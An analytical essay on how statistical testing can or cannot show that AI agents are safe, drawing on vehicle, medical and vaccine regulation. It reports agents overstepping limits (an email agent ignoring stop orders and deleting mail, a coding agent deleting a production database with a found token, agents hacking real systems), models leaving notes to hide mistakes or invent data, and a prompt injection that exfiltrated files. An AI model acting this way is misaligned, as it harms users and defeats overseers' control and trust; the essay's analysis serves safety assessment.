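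A reader can see some of the recent trend by subtracting one edition of Waymo's data from the next. The fleet had roughly 25 injury crashes in the second quarter of 2026, or about 0.5 per million miles, compared with 0.71 per million up to March. This doesn't prove improvement, because the numbers are small and Waymo may have revised older reports between editions. But the quarterly figure is evidence about recent software, and the total for all years provides little of that.

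Waymo tests each candidate release against acceptance criteria and uses a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, to explain why the vehicle is safe enough to deploy. It uses the pooled road record later to check this approval process, not to approve the release. If dozens of releases have passed the same process and the crash rate has stayed low, the next release to pass it will probably be safe too. This inference is sensible, but it depends on the process staying the same and the next release resembling the earlier ones.

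### The same calculation for agents

Suppose a company wants to show that its agent takes a harmful action in no more than one session in 100,000. It needs 300,000 harm-free sessions with each version. A vendor with 50,000 sessions a day would reach that number in six days, but a company with 500 a day would need 600 days. The table gives the lowest rate of harmful sessions that a company could demonstrate for a version before replacing it, if none of that version's sessions were harmful.

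| Sessions per day | Version lasts 7 days | Version lasts 30 days | Version lasts 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 3 million |

Large vendors can therefore keep up with frequent changes in theory, but small deployers can't, even if they change their agent only twice a year. The figures also hold only if somebody notices every harm. If people notice only one in ten, the company needs ten times as many sessions. The bound is also an average, so it doesn't apply to adaptive attackers.

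The large vendor's position is weaker than it appears in the table. If it updates the agent weekly and needs six days of live use to demonstrate the bound, it has only one day to use the evidence before the next update. By then, customers have already been exposed to most of the risk that the test was supposed to measure.

The vendor's evidence may not apply to a small deployer, because it comes from customers with different prompts, tools and data. If 1% of the vendor's traffic had one harmful session in 1,000 and the rest had none, the overall rate would be one in 100,000. The vendor's claim would be true, but a customer in that 1% would face a risk 100 times higher.

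Agents are faster to test than cars because a developer can copy a frozen version, run thousands of sessions in parallel in a sandbox, and finish in hours what would take a small deployer 600 days. At an assumed 10 cents per session, 300,000 sessions would cost $30,000. Some companies can afford that, and it is much less than a fleet of cars would cost, but the results apply to real use only to the extent that the sandbox sessions resemble real ones.

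The sessions also need to be reasonably independent. Three hundred thousand repetitions of the same invoice task provide little evidence about other tasks. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied cases where an assessor can't assume independence. They found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system can end up less confident after a long run of successes, because a run with no failures may be a sign that the tests keep exercising the same easy cases. In some of their scenarios, a few failures would have been more reassuring than none.

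### How often agents really change

The models used in AI agents seem to change less often than every week, the pace people often claim for agents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, so its largest model at the time changed about every three months. Changes to prompts and tools are harder to count because many are never made public. Several parts of an agent can also change separately, so it is a mistake to treat it as one product with one version number, as the weekly claim does.

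| Part | Who usually changes it | Can the deployer freeze it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's provider | Often, by choosing a dated version until the provider retires it |
| Prompt and settings | The deployer, or the vendor of a packaged agent | Yes, if the deployer controls them |
| Local tools | The deployer | Yes |
| Remote tools and services | The company that runs them | Usually not |
| Memory and saved files | The agent and its users | Only by resetting them or switching them off |

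A deployer that can freeze the model may not have done so. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. After an update, the deployer's certificate applies to a configuration that no longer exists. The difference between versions can be large. Claude Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in the Shade coding test, but the next change may not be an improvement.

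Anthropic draws a similar distinction between local and remote tools. A company can read a local tool's code, pin its version and know that it won't change. A remote tool can change at any time after approval, so the original decision to trust it may no longer apply. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory and advises treating any others as untrusted. It also suggests trying those tools on fake data first, which is sensible but shows only how a tool behaves at the time of the test.

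Memory is the least obvious source of change. Agents increasingly keep notes and files from one session to the next, and Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved there will load again each time the agent starts. So even if nobody has updated anything, an agent may behave differently in its thousandth session than it did when it passed the test.

Vendors change safeguards too. Anthropic at first ran Cowork's entire agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own. When the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the part of the agent that decides what to do outside it and left code execution inside. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still controls what the agent's code can reach. That may well be right, but it is an engineering argument about which protections still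 apply, and a count of harm-free sessions from before the change could not have established it.

Even if a deployer freezes every part of a system, the conditions of use can still change. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of hospital software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the mix of patients changed and several systems began to underestimate the risk for some of them. The usual accuracy score remained fairly stable, which hid the problem. An agent may have similar trouble when a supplier redesigns its invoices, so refusing all updates doesn't necessarily make a deployer safer.

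### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

A developer that can't start from zero after every update needs a justified way to reuse what it already knows. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) develops one for vehicles, called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor uses prior knowledge to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. When failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on the details of the initial probabilities, which the assessor can rarely justify.

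The conservative version asks for much less. The assessor states only a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious target $\varepsilon$. The method then considers every set of prior probabilities consistent with that statement and uses the least favourable one. When testing produces no failures, the least favourable case is a system that either only just meets the target or is only just worse than the bound $p$ that the assessor wants to claim. Each mile without a failure shifts the odds slightly towards the better alternative. To reach confidence $c$ in the bound, the developer needs approximately

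$$n = \frac{\ln\frac{c}{1-c} - \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}{p-\varepsilon}$$

Zhao and colleagues took RAND's human death rate as the bound and a rate 100 times lower as the target. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the vehicle met the target would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident in the bound. An assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million. (The two kinds of 95% confidence have different meanings, so the comparison is only approximate.)

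For the agent with a bound of one harmful action per 100,000 sessions, the formula reduces the requirement from 300,000 sessions to about 75,000, given a target 100 times lower than the bound and 90% prior confidence. A company with 500 sessions a day would still need five months. If its prior confidence were 95%, it would need no sessions, because it would already have the confidence it was trying to establish. The value of the calculation therefore depends almost entirely on where the prior confidence comes from.

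A single death during the test would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion under the same assumptions. The increase is this large because the assessor has allowed for the possibility that a vehicle meeting the target is almost perfect, and one death would be strong evidence against that. Salako and Zhao likewise found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing required.

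Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods, and they may keep the whole vehicle's reliability fairly constant while the learned parts change. The closest equivalent for an agent is a limit enforced by infrastructure outside the model. The previous model's record would be a much weaker basis for confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that reliability tests must use the same software version, and that data from earlier versions probably can't support a claim about machine-learning components because nobody can explain how they work.

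The method assumes a constant failure rate. To study a changing system, Zhao and colleagues used a different technique, which fits a trend to past failures and projects it forward. They applied eight such models to 528 occasions over 51 months when a Waymo test car returned control to its human driver. After the team corrected the models for their past errors, most estimated that the next such event was typically 7,000 to 8,000 miles away. These estimates are useful for planning tests, but the team warns against using them to certify safety, because the latest update might greatly increase the failure rate and the models would not reflect this until the next failure.

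Later research applies this kind of reasoning to gradual deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues in which a developer first deploys on a small scale, with a conservative prediction for only a limited period ahead. As harm-free use accumulates, the prediction becomes more favourable and the developer can expand deployment. This limits the damage from a bad version, though an update that significantly changes the failure rate would still make the prediction unreliable.

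In medicine, the influenza vaccine changes on a schedule. Every February, the World Health Organization recommends which strains to include for the next northern winter. Manufacturers substitute the new strains but keep the rest of the process the same. They could not finish a full trial before the season began, so regulators generally approve the new vaccine without a new trial of whether it prevents illness. Regulators rely instead on bridging evidence, such as tests of purity and potency, which connects the new version to what they know about earlier ones.

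The arrangement works because the change is narrow and decades of use support the assumption that a new strain won't make the vaccine dangerous. Effectiveness is less certain. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that vaccination reduced the risk of illness needing medical care by 60% in the 2010–11 season but by only 19% in 2014–15, when the main circulating virus no longer matched the vaccine well. Health agencies therefore measure effectiveness every year.

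Replacing an agent's model is a much bigger change than replacing a vaccine strain, and is perhaps closer to inventing a new kind of vaccine. Even a small prompt edit may have broad effects, as Bellay and colleagues noted. Agent developers also lack a counterpart to the potency test, a quick laboratory measure long used alongside results from patients. An attack success rate on a fixed benchmark can't fill that role, because adaptive attackers succeed much more often than the benchmark's fixed attacks.

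### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that resembles what agent developers need. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of a medical device lists the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will test each change and what results the change must achieve, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker doesn't have to apply again to release a listed change that passes its tests. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

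For example, a company might use a plan to retrain software that detects fractures on X-rays so that it works with a new brand of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the minimum share of fractures the software must find. The company couldn't use the plan to add tumour detection, because a plan can't take a device outside its intended use. Changes that the plan doesn't describe, or that fail its tests, aren't covered either and may need a new application.

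Chakraborty supports this kind of continuing oversight but objects that the FDA's guidance doesn't specify how to measure safety over time. He proposes thresholds that would trigger extra human review or suspend the software when its predictions drift. His only numerical demonstration is a simulation, which illustrates the proposal but doesn't show that it would prevent harm in a hospital.

The plans apply to medical devices, but an agent developer could adopt the same structure voluntarily. The developer's plan might allow prompt updates and moves between dated model versions, provided that each new configuration passes a fixed set of tests before release. Giving the agent a tool that can send money would require a fresh assessment. The structure is weakest where it relies on intended use, which is clear for fracture detection but very vague for an agent that people use for whatever comes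 up. If a remote service changes without notice, nobody knows to run the tests, so the deployer would have to rerun them on a schedule as well as after its own changes.

Automatic retesting works much better for common failures than for rare ones. Suppose an update doubles the share of tasks on which an agent emails the wrong person, from 2% to 4%. A developer that ran about 1,100 tasks on each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the update instead doubled the rate of a harm from one in 100,000 sessions to two, the developer would need more than 2 million sessions on each version for the same chance. The second update would almost certainly pass a retest of ordinary size.

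Frequent updates also raise the chance that a harmful one gets through testing. If one update in ten is harmful and the retest catches 95% of those, a company that updates weekly has about a 23% chance of releasing at least one harmful update in a year. With four updates a year, the chance is about 2%. Waiting and combining changes delays security fixes and makes faults harder to trace, but a company that can't test well still has good reason to change its agent less often.

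### Knowing which evidence has expired

A maintained safety case helps by recording what each safety claim depends on. Lee and colleagues describe a common format in which a developer breaks the case into claims, supports each with evidence, and states the argument that connects them. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants can often leave a finished case largely unchanged until the design changes. Lee and colleagues want AI developers to update theirs with every round of testing, link the claims to live measurements, and keep a registry of past versions so that auditors can see what changed.

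The developer of an agent that pays invoices might claim that it can't pay anyone outside an approved list, and cite tests of the bank's payment controls as evidence. If those controls are independent of the model, the claim still holds after the model is replaced. The developer might also claim that the agent rarely obeys instructions hidden in an invoice, based on a red-team test of the old model. That test no longer supports the claim once the new model goes into service. Without a record of which evidence depends on the model, the developer might repeat tests that are still valid and overlook the one that isn't.

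A safety case doesn't supply missing evidence, and it can get dependencies wrong. For example, the developer might not realise that the new model can reach a second payment service that the bank's controls don't cover. Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aircraft accidents suggests that such omissions are a bigger danger than badly run tests. Outsiders need to be able to challenge the case, and the developer needs to reopen it when an incident contradicts it.

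One-off certification of an agent is misleading once the model, tools or services have changed, unless the certificate covers only protections that don't depend on them. A record pooled across versions is also misleading when a vendor presents it as proof that the latest version is safe. Agreed limits on change, with automatic retesting, help with failures common enough to appear in the retest, provided that the test tasks resemble real use and the developer is willing to withhold a version that fails. A company with 500 sessions a day won't get a meaningful result from retesting in live use for a rare and irreversible harm. It would do better to rely on a payment limit or a delay before deletion, which it can test separately and leave in place when the model changes.

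## Actions across services nobody can list in advance

An agent's test results can mislead if the conditions of use differ from those of the test, even if nobody attacks or updates the agent. Vehicle and robotics engineers reduce this problem by listing the conditions that can vary and limiting each one, so that tests within the limits cover most of what the machine will encounter. An agent's conditions are much harder to list because they include other organisations' services, forgotten saved credentials, and whatever is in the user's files.

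### How a declared domain makes road testing finite

An operational design domain limits what testers have to check. In 2021, German regulators approved a Mercedes-Benz system that drives without supervision on suitable stretches of motorway, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h. The company didn't have to show that it could handle a village crossroads or a mountain pass, because the system doesn't operate there.

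Within the domain, testers write scenarios, which are short sequences of events such as another car cutting in. They then choose values for each quantity that can vary. For example, seven speeds, ten gaps between the cars, five rates of cutting in and two road surfaces make 700 runs, which a simulator can finish quickly. The values in between matter less because braking distances change smoothly. A car that stops in time with a gap of 10 metres will almost certainly do so with a gap of 12.

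The remaining conditions are the ones outside the domain, where the car must hand over to a driver or stop. If $D$ is the declared domain, the harm rate in use has two parts:

$$U = \sum_{x \in D} p_{\text{use}}(x)\,h(x) \;+\; \sum_{x \notin D} p_{\text{use}}(x)\,h(x)$$

Scenario tests estimate a self-driving car's risk within its operating domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. The risk outside that domain stays small only if the car reliably stops driving there and can stop safely. A robotaxi company can refuse trips beyond its mapped streets, but the car usually has to detect sudden fog itself.

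The UN forum behind the vehicle-security regulation has now built this approach into international rules. On 24 June it adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of a draft, says manufacturers must define the operational design domain and use a safety case to show that they have validated the system for its intended scope.

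Besides scenarios, the rules require virtual, track and real-world tests, as well as monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) adds that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. Regulators evidently expect the tests to miss some hazards even when the manufacturer has declared the domain carefully.

### Training a robot for a range of possible worlds

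Roboticists cope with inaccurate simulators using a related method called domain randomisation. If the friction of a robot's fingertips is probably about 0.7, they might train the controller in thousands of simulations with values from 0.4 to 1.0 instead of trying to measure it exactly. They might also vary the weight of the object, the delay in the motors and the lighting. If every real value falls within its range, the real world should be like one more simulation for the controller.

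In 2019, OpenAI trained a controller for a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The training software automatically widened the ranges of simulated conditions as the controller improved, and the controller got about 13,000 years of simulated practice. OpenAI then ran ten trials on the physical hand, with a cube that needed 26 turns to solve. The best controller solved it in two trials and got at least halfway in six. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the full success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. A controller trained with manually chosen ranges never got halfway.

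OpenAI's robot hand also kept working, though less well, when researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together or nudged the cube with a toy giraffe. The simulations had included none of these conditions. Broad variation in training can therefore help with conditions that nobody listed, but OpenAI presented these tests mainly as demonstrations, and they don't establish a failure rate.

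Agent developers can borrow the method by varying the length of documents, the names of tools, the permissions on an account and the errors that a service returns. But they have to think of each variation, and many have no natural range. Engineers can use experience to set a range for friction, which is a single number, but nobody can do that for an interface that another company will publish next month.

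### Estimating what the catalogue has missed

The number of possible combinations grows very quickly even when a developer can name every service. Suppose an agent can have no access, read access or write access to each of 30 services. That gives $3^{30}$, or about 206 trillion, possible sets of permissions, without counting differences in the data the services hold or the order in which the agent uses them.

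Software testers partly solve this problem by testing combinations of a few conditions at a time. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that most failures in the software they studied required only one or two conditions, and none required more than six at once. The 30 services have only 3,915 pairs of permission settings, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. The technique is useful for agents too, but it covers only the conditions the tester has listed.

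A developer can estimate how often the list will fall short without knowing what is missing from it. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If $N$ sessions include $n_1$ combinations of services, credentials and data that appeared only once, the chance that the next session has a new combination is approximately

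$$\hat p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1}{N}$$

If 120 of 1,000 sessions each show a combination that appears in no other session, the next session has about a 12% chance of showing a new combination. If the order of the sessions is random, any of the 1,000 could have come last, and 120 of them would then have shown a combination absent from the previous 999. The next session should show a new combination about equally often.

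Suppose tests have shown that the agent does harm in one session in 100,000 when the combination of services is familiar, but the rate is one in 1,000 when the combination is new. If 12% of sessions involve new combinations, the overall rate would be about 13 in 100,000, and more than 90% of the harm would come from sessions that the tests didn't represent.

Collecting more sessions may help only slowly. If the number of distinct combinations grows with the square root of the number of sessions, the chance of a new one would still be about 3.8% after 10,000 sessions and 1.2% after 100,000. By contrast, an agent that meets only 50 equally common combinations would almost certainly have met all of them within the first 1,000 sessions.

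The estimate depends on what counts as a combination. For the same agent, a developer who records only the names of the services will find fewer new combinations than one who also records the credentials and the amount of data. The estimate also relies on future users resembling past ones, and it measures the chance of a new combination rather than the chance of harm.

### A test inbox and a real one

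In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her main email account to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that operate a user's accounts and computer. Yue wrote that the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small "toy inbox". She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but in the real inbox it began removing emails in bulk.

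The best evidence is the screenshots Yue posted, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described along with her account. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue said she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

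The number of emails the agent removed is less certain. In *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, Çıtak (2026) writes that Yue reported over 200 deleted emails, but the post by Yue that the article reproduces contains no number. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a message in which the agent refers to "hundreds" that it trashed or archived. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered most of them. Çıtak also writes that the agent stopped after it recognised its mistake, but Yue told the agent that she had had to kill all its processes.

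Yue says the larger inbox triggered compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary. Yue thinks the summary left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible, and Çıtak reports that OpenClaw users had complained of losing context in the same way. But Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out.

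When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question restated the rule. A language model can produce an apology from the question alone, whether or not the rule was in its context when it deleted the emails. Only a log of the text the model received before each command could show whether the rule was there.

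If Yue is right about compaction, more testing on the small inbox wouldn't have helped. Sessions there never grew long enough to trigger compaction, so in the notation for $M$ and $U$, $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ was zero where $h(x)$ was high. Thousands of successful sessions would have made her more confident without revealing the fault. A Good–Turing estimate would also have missed the fault unless someone had recorded inbox size, because the email service and the task were much the same as in testing.

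The incident is a warning about test conditions, but it is also a good argument for improving them, because inbox size is easy to name and vary. A developer might well have found the problem by using domain randomisation, with inboxes of 20 to 200,000 messages. Yue could also have let the agent work on a copy of her real inbox.

### A staging task and an account-wide token

Two months later, an agent deleted a company's live database while working on another task. Jer Crane gave the first public account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. His company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes away from the production system that customers use.

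According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the production database. Crane wrote that this took nine seconds, without any request for confirmation.

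Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed the main technical facts: the agent had found a long-lived token on the user's machine, the token had the widest access available, and Railway's API, the interface through which other software sends it commands, carried out the deletion at once. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company has since added that delay to the API.

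Other parts of Crane's account are disputed or out of date. He wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including some that work for only one project, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Before Railway recovered the database, Crane also reported that three months of bookings were gone because the recent backups were on the deleted volume. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that he later confirmed the recovery. Techzine reported that some data couldn't be fully recovered, but Railway says the customer has all of it back. Techzine's report probably reflects Crane's earlier account.

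The recovery didn't undo all the damage. According to Crane, rental firms had customers arriving on Saturday morning and no record of who they were, and he spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's answer when he asked why it had deleted the volume. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. That may be true, but the model composed the answer afterwards, so it isn't a record of what caused the action. The answer does quote one of the agent's rules, which forbade destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, so the rule's wording didn't cover deleting a storage volume, though its spirit clearly did.

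Crane also quotes the first reaction of Railway's chief executive, who wrote that this shouldn't have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, which also holds destructive changes for the user to review. But PocketOS was using Cursor, whose agent bypassed those protections by calling an older part of the API directly. Tests of Railway's agent couldn't show what another company's agent would do with a customer's token.

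The deletion required several conditions at once. Someone had left a token in a file, the token allowed far more than its purpose required, the API carried out deletions immediately, and the agent supplied the identifier of a production volume. PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway each controlled only some of these conditions, so each could have tested its own part thoroughly without testing the combination.

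Some of these conditions were ordinary security lapses that a careful reviewer would have noticed. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes a security executive who called the incident an access-control failure and a predictable outcome of how companies deploy agents. That seems fair, but it supports a remedy other than testing more scenarios. A reviewer could have seen that the token was too powerful without predicting that a credential would fail in staging or what the agent would do about it.

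### Narrow agents and open roads

For some agents, a developer can list every possible action in advance. An agent that reads invoices, looks up suppliers and drafts payments for someone else to send may need only three tools. The invoices can still contain anything, including planted instructions, but the developer can test every tool with every permission, and a Good–Turing estimate from the agent's logs might soon fall close to zero.

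The number of tools is a poor measure of how narrow an agent is. A coding agent may have just one tool, a command line, and reach almost any service on the internet through it. Similarly, PocketOS's agent had a narrow task, confined to staging, but the token extended its real domain to the whole Railway account.

Roads also present situations that nobody can list in advance. The robotaxi that ran into an articulated bus was driving on ordinary city streets, and no developer has listed every object that might fall off a lorry. If vehicle engineers can manage with an incomplete list, perhaps agent developers can too.

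Unfamiliar objects on a road often call for the same response. A car that can't tell a mattress from a crate can slow down and steer around either. But two software commands that differ only in an identifier may have very different effects, with one deleting a scratch file and the other a company's bookings. Success with one command is therefore much weaker evidence about the other than a car's safe stop at 10 metres is about a stop at 12. Road hazards can also be deceptive, as when a harmless plastic bag looks like a rock, but vehicle testers can usually infer more about untested cases that lie between the ones they tested.

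In some respects, agents are easier to test than robots or cars. A developer can often make an exact copy of a database or mailbox and run the agent on it, whereas a robot's simulator only approximates the physical world. An agent can also stop halfway through most tasks with little harm, while a car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard. It is harder to get the agent to stop at the right moment. If it had to stop for every new combination, and 12% of sessions had one, a company with 500 sessions a day would face about 60 interruptions a day.

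### Declaring what the agent can do

Scenario catalogues are good for finding faults. On their own, they give false assurance about the safety of an agent that can reach services outside the catalogue, because a high pass rate doesn't cover the combinations that testers left out. A developer who relies on a catalogue should at least publish the share of real sessions that had no counterpart in it and explain how finely they distinguished combinations.

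A declared domain is a better remedy, but only if something other than the agent enforces it. Yue declared hers in an instruction, and PocketOS relied on project rules and the agent's understanding of what belonged to staging. In both cases, the agent could still act outside the domain. Crane and Techzine both conclude that written rules for a model aren't enforceable controls. Their accounts support that conclusion even if the agents' explanations of their own behaviour are wrong.

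The domain also has to describe something the deployer can control. Vehicle developers mostly declare conditions, such as weather and road type. An agent's deployer can't list every email the agent might read, but it can list what the agent's credentials allow. Railway's newer connection for agents works roughly this way: the user chooses which projects the agent can reach, the tokens expire quickly, and the agent has a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", which is too strong, since an agent allowed to change a project can still make the wrong changes.

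For some tasks, the boundary can be simple. Yue wanted only suggestions, so her agent needed permission to read her email but not to change it. If the email service had enforced read-only access, the agent might still have lost her instruction or made poor suggestions, but it couldn't have deleted anything through that connection.

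## Harm that is informational and often unseen

When agents deleted their data, Summer Yue watched her emails disappear, and the rental firms that relied on PocketOS noticed their missing bookings on the first morning they needed them. If either agent had instead sent a copy of the data to a stranger, the inbox and the database would have looked the same. The accuracy of a harm rate, whether measured in a test or in live use, depends on people being able to see the harm, and they often can't see the harm agents cause.

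### What doctors and road-safety analysts count

In drug trials, researchers count deaths, hospital admissions and other adverse events, and divide them by the number of patients or the years of treatment. Road-safety analysts count deaths, injuries and airbag deployments per million miles. Airbag deployments are especially convenient to count because a sensor triggers the airbag when a car slows too abruptly, so nobody has to judge how bad the crash was or report it.

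Medicine and road safety both undercount harm. Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report side effects. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. The US road-safety regulator estimates that police records miss about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone, but very few fatal ones.

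Researchers could estimate these gaps because they could compare the reports with other sources. They searched hospital files for unreported reactions and surveyed households by telephone about their crashes. Analysts can then correct for the gaps. Waymo, for example, raises the human injury rate in its comparisons to account for crashes not reported to the police.

Medicine also has harms that nobody recognises at the time. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004 after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and other cardiovascular events among patients taking it as among those on a placebo. Doctors had little reason to blame the pill for a patient's heart attack, but hospitals still recorded the heart attack, so comparing the two groups could reveal the cause. When an AI agent leaks a file, there may be no record that anyone was harmed.

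### What a clean record is worth

Let $p$ be the chance that a session causes harm, and $d$ the detection probability, as before. Recorded harm then appears in a share $p \times d$ of sessions, so by the rule of three a tester needs

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p \times d}$$

sessions with no recorded harm. The table applies this to the company that wants to show a rate of no more than one harmful session in 100,000.

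| Detection probability | Sessions needed to show 1 in 100,000 | What 300,000 sessions with no recorded harm would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | at most 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 600,000 | at most 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 3 million | at most 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 30 million | at most 1 in 1,000 |

If the company knows nothing about $d$, its clean record sets no limit on $p$. Even an average value may not help much. Suppose an agent's wrong payments and leaks are equally common, and people notice 90% of the wrong payments but 1% of the leaks. The average $d$ is about 0.46, which is no use for judging the risk of leaks.

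Changes in $d$ can also look like changes in safety. If a safeguard halves an agent's harm rate while better logging raises $d$ from 0.1 to 0.5, recorded incidents rise to 2.5 times their previous level. A manager who judged the safeguard by recorded incidents would probably remove it.

A similar problem affects a comparison in Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian report on incidents that OpenAI disclosed. Models write summaries when a session gets long, and some had used them to leave themselves instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct. One agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked. OpenAI's monitoring found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it checked while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The rate fell eightfold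 if the monitoring worked equally well on both models, but only fourfold if it caught half as large a share of the instructions with Astra.

Some safeguards themselves lower $d$. Anthropic's Cowork isolates code in a virtual machine, which also keeps out the security software that many companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, though Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The isolation may well prevent harm, but a company that saw fewer incidents after adopting it couldn't tell how much of the drop came from weaker monitoring.

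### Breaches found months later

If planted instructions lead an agent to send private data to an attacker, according to Anthropic, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call." In one case an outsider reported to the company, hidden instructions in a user's file made Cowork upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and Anthropic's service was on the approved list.

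Developers can find more of this harm by rereading the records of what their agents did, as Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. In six runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open.

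Four of the six runs hit the same company, where Claude extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the package registry's security software removed it. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

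The day before this review began, Anthropic knew of no such breach in the 141,006 runs. The rule of three would have put the rate below about one in 47,000. The review found six breaches, or about one in 23,500 runs, which is twice that limit, and it may have missed some. These figures can't be applied to ordinary customers, because Claude was told to attack something in the tests and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products. The runs also weren't independent, because they shared a faulty setup. But the limit of one in 47,000 was wrong because $d$ had been zero for these six breaches.

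In Australia, news of a breach went through several more delays before it reached the people responsible. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one agency, then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

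OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for public tip-offs, and staff opened the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

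OpenAI told the agency that its agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. This is better evidence than the portal's operators noticing nothing in 12 weeks, because OpenAI could check records of the agent's activity. Its strength still depends on how complete those records were.

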